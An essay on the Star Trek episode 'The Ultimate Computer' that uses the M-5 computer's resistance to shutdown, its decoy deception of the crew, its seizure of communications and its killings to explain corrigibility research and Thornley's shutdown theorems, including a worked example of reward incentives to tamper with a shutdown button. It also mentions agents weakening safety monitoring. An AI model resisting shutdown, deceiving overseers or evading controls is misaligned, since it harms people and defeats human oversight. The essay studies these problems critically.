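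Kirk then tries to reach the machine, but the force field stops him. Scott had been uneasy from the start about connecting the M-5 to the engines and, as Reactor's recap points out, refused to do it until Kirk specifically ordered him to. That was probably the last easy chance to keep power from the M-5. Harper later tried to cut the supply, but by then the computer could draw on the warp engines directly.

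Spock and Scott next work on a relay that carries the M-5's commands to the helm and navigation. Sulu and the navigator, Chekov, briefly think they have regained control of the ship, but the M-5 has left the relay live as a decoy, and the crew has lost time it badly needed before the war games.

Nobody outside can help, because the M-5 also runs communications. During the first drill, it answered Wesley's hail before Uhura, the communications officer, could, which looked like efficiency at the time. In the war games, it blocks the crew's messages and, according to the blog *Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek* (2026), answers the other ships itself. The crew can hear Starfleet give Wesley permission to destroy them, but they can't reply.

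That leaves Daystrom, who knows the M-5 better than anyone but spends most of the crisis protecting it. He compares it to a child that has made a mistake, and wants to correct it instead of shutting it off. Kirk has to hold him back while Spock works on the relay. When Daystrom finally appeals to the M-5, it tells him that they must survive, and he assures it that nothing can hurt it. As far as the episode shows, he never built in a command that it had to obey, so he could only try to persuade it.

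All these attempts fail largely because Starfleet handed over every system on the ship before anyone had tested how to take them back. *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer* (2021), a blog post that searches the dialogue for details of the fictional society, quotes Wesley's list of tests. They all measure how well the M-5 can run a ship, and he mentions no test of stopping it.

An early test of the off switch might not have revealed much, since the M-5 could have complied while it had no reason to resist. Starfleet would have done better to keep some of the ship's systems out of its control. Uhura could have kept control of the radio, for example, without spoiling the experiment.

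*Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek* asks why Starfleet didn't put the M-5 in a purpose-built robot ship with no life support. That would have been safer for Kirk's crew, but nobody would have been aboard to argue with the computer, and argument is the only thing that stops it.

### The shutdown problem

AI researchers have studied a more general form of the crew's problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible system lets people change it or turn it off, preferably helps them do so, and doesn't deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the system repairs it or at least reports the failure. It also stays correctable when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

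The M-5 was fighting to stay in existence. This differs from the case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which affects whether people can see what a system is doing.

Shutdown is the simplest kind of correction, and it is hard enough. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that meets three requirements:

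1. It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The M-5 does not shut down when Kirk uses the switch, and it uses force to stop anyone from trying another way. Its competence is harder to judge, because it runs the ship very well until it goes out of its way to destroy a harmless freighter.

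Many machines meet all three requirements without any special design. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. It doesn't know that people could turn it off, and it couldn't stop them if it did. The Enterprise's older computers seem to be safe for similar reasons. The problem begins when a machine understands that people can turn it off and is able to stop them.

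It may seem odd to worry about an agent that wants someone to press its button. Soares and colleagues show how easily this can happen when designers reward an agent for shutting down. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for doing its job and 20 for shutting down on command. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button, but the agent can reduce this to 10 per cent by giving up 10 points' worth of work. Its expected scores are:

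leave the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

interfere: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83

So the agent interferes with the button. If the reward for shutting down rises to 180, leaving the button alone is worth 140 points. But if the agent can make a press 90 per cent likely by giving up 10 points' worth of work, it scores 171. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that its programmers would want to shut it down.

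A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives in this example. But an agent that gets the same reward whether or not anyone presses the button also has no incentive to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues examined several designs and found none that met all their requirements.

Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider range of agents. The first concerns agents that think at least one step ahead and meet some basic conditions of consistency. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers that. This assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering and has no objection to doing so.

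Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent with no preference about the shutdown button. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and always prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between finding three facts before an early shutdown and finding three in a longer run. It must then prefer four facts in the longer run to three in the shorter one, which gives it a reason to avoid the early shutdown. If each run can yield from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. The same reasoning would apply to an M-5 that counted lives saved.

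In practice, interfering with a shutdown button takes time and energy, which might deter an agent. Thornley's third theorem shows that this won't always be enough. An agent with even a little patience will sometimes accept a worse result now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. This is a problem for designers because a starship's computer has to plan ahead to be of much use.

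The theorems don't show that every capable AI will resist shutdown, since a real system may not have the orderly preferences they assume. Thornley mainly wants to use them to find a solution. To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, designers have to make it violate at least one of the proofs' conditions. The one he was exploring is that an agent can always rank two outcomes or treat them as equally good. People often can't do this when, for example, they are torn between careers in medicine and music, and a small pay rise in one of them wouldn't settle it. An agent that felt this way about long and short runs might have no reason to give anything up for either.

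Thornley is less hopeful about training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. He doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong enough and covered every relevant case. The M-5's objection to murder seems sincere, but it has this weakness because it doesn't cover anyone the M-5 has classed as an enemy.

### Would hardware safeguards have helped?

Designers could also try to make resistance impossible, whatever the machine prefers. In June 2026 the opinion writer Mike Fredenburg cited the M-5 as a warning in a piece calling for hardware safeguards. A story can't be evidence that a safeguard would work, and this one doesn't obviously support him, since Harper dies trying to disconnect the hardware.

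Still, Harper was improvising against a machine that already controlled the ship. The phasers are a better example for Fredenburg's argument, because the M-5 could turn them up to full power by itself. Starfleet could probably have saved hundreds of lives, without understanding the M-5's motives, by fitting the phasers with a mechanical limiter that could only be removed by hand and taking the torpedoes off the ship.

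Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that would resist its makers if it could and then rely on restraints to stop it, because a machine cleverer than its makers might find a way round limits that looked solid to them. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The M-5 fits their warning, since nobody aboard expected it to connect itself to the engines with a beam of energy.

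But that beam is also a reason not to read too much into the crew's failure to physically disconnect the M-5, because real computers can't put a force field around their power supply. They may be able to copy themselves to other machines, though, which is one of the methods Thornley lists and something the M-5 never tries. Cutting the power to one computer would then not be enough. Even so, a limiter on the phasers would have been well worth fitting.

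### How Kirk wins the argument

Kirk has no such limiter, so he has to talk. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The M-5's purpose is to protect human life.
2. It has murdered the crew of the Excalibur.
3. The penalty for murder is death.
4. Therefore the M-5 must die.

Kirk gets the M-5 to supply most of the argument. It states its purpose and denies that it could have committed murder. He tells it to scan the Excalibur, and it finds nobody alive. When he asks for the penalty for murder, it answers "Death." Daystrom had already told the M-5 that it was killing people, but that didn't stop it. Kirk does better partly because he asks questions and lets the computer's sensors provide the evidence. Unlike Daystrom, he also doesn't drift into talking about his career.

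The conclusion doesn't strictly need the premise about protecting life, but that premise rules out the M-5's excuse that it has to survive for humanity's sake. The argument also doesn't establish that a murderer should carry out the sentence personally, at once and without a trial, so a human defendant could accept everything Kirk says and still ask for one.

So Kirk's argument works only on an unusual kind of machine. The M-5 has to share Daystrom's view that murder is wrong and deserves death, believe the scan, and act on its conclusion. In the British tests, Claude Mythos 5 could recognise the harm but failed to act on that recognition.

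The M-5 may even be wrong about the penalty for murder. Green says that the Federation, the state Starfleet serves, no longer executes murderers, and she attributes the M-5's answer to Daystrom's "surprisingly old-fashioned values". *The Ultimate Computer (episode)* also suggests that the M-5 is giving its own or Daystrom's opinion. An earlier story, "The Menagerie", established that only one of Starfleet's general orders still carried the death penalty. But *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer* takes the M-5's answer as a statement of current law. If Green is right, Kirk's argument works partly because the M-5 is mistaken about the law, and a better-informed M-5 would have had a good reply.

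### Is the M-5 well-meaning but mistaken?

The M-5's surrender is the best evidence that it means well. It has fought for its survival, then gives it up for a moral rule, which a purely selfish machine would have no reason to do. But Kirk had already used a similar argument on a machine with no goodwill.

In "The Changeling", from earlier in the same season, the Enterprise meets Nomad, an old Earth space probe that has merged with an alien one and now destroys whatever it considers imperfect. Force is useless against it, too. *Star Trek the Original Series Rewatch* (2015) remarks that Sulu hits it squarely with a torpedo to no effect. Nomad kills Scott and later revives him, and it spares the ship because it mistakes Kirk for its creator. Kirk finally tells it that he isn't, which means that Nomad has made an error and, by its own rule, must destroy itself. It breaks down and explodes just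 after the crew gets it off the ship.

Nomad applies a terrible rule consistently, even to itself, and doesn't repent. This weakens the case for the M-5's good intentions, because a machine can evidently lose this kind of argument without caring about anybody. The M-5 does at least give a moral reason for stopping. "Well-meaning but mistaken" is a fair description of it by the end, though too kind for when it was ignoring Daystrom.

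Kirk's method seems to depend on finding a rule the machine already accepts. In James Blish's prose version of the episode, the crew also tries to disable the M-5 by asking it for the last digit of the square root of two, which doesn't have one. According to *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer*, this fails.

An appeal to conscience can't replace an off switch, even when it works. People most need to switch off a machine when it has bad values, rejects the evidence or no longer listens, and Kirk's argument would have failed in any of these cases. The argument also couldn't have saved the Excalibur, because one of its premises is that the ship's crew is dead. Kirk might have argued from Harper's death earlier, but Daystrom had already explained it as an accident, and the M-5 could have done the same.

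### The ship after the shutdown

The M-5 hands the ship back disabled, with its shields down. Spock concludes that it is leaving itself open to attack to atone for its crime. If he is right, the M-5 intends to atone for killing people in a way that will kill everyone else on the Enterprise. It has accepted that murder is wrong, but it still overlooks the people in its way, as it did with Harper.

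Thornley calls an agent "shutdown-averse" if it tries to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed and "shutdown-seeking" if it tries to cause the press. Within a short conversation, the M-5 goes from shutdown-averse to nearly shutdown-seeking, and it is dangerous in both states. Soares and colleagues note that defining a safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem, which they assume is solved so that they can study the rest. For the M-5, a safe shutdown would have meant first returning the helm and the radio to the crew, and leaving the shields up until Kirk could explain himself to Wesley.

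Kirk's crew has to rely on Wesley's judgement. Wesley sees a ship that has just killed hundreds of people suddenly go quiet, and he suspects a trap. His suspicion is sensible, because the M-5 had already fooled Spock and Scott with a decoy. If this had been another trick, he could have lost another ship by holding fire.

Kirk says afterwards that any other commander would simply have destroyed the Enterprise. But Kirk knew Wesley. "I gambled on his humanity," he says.
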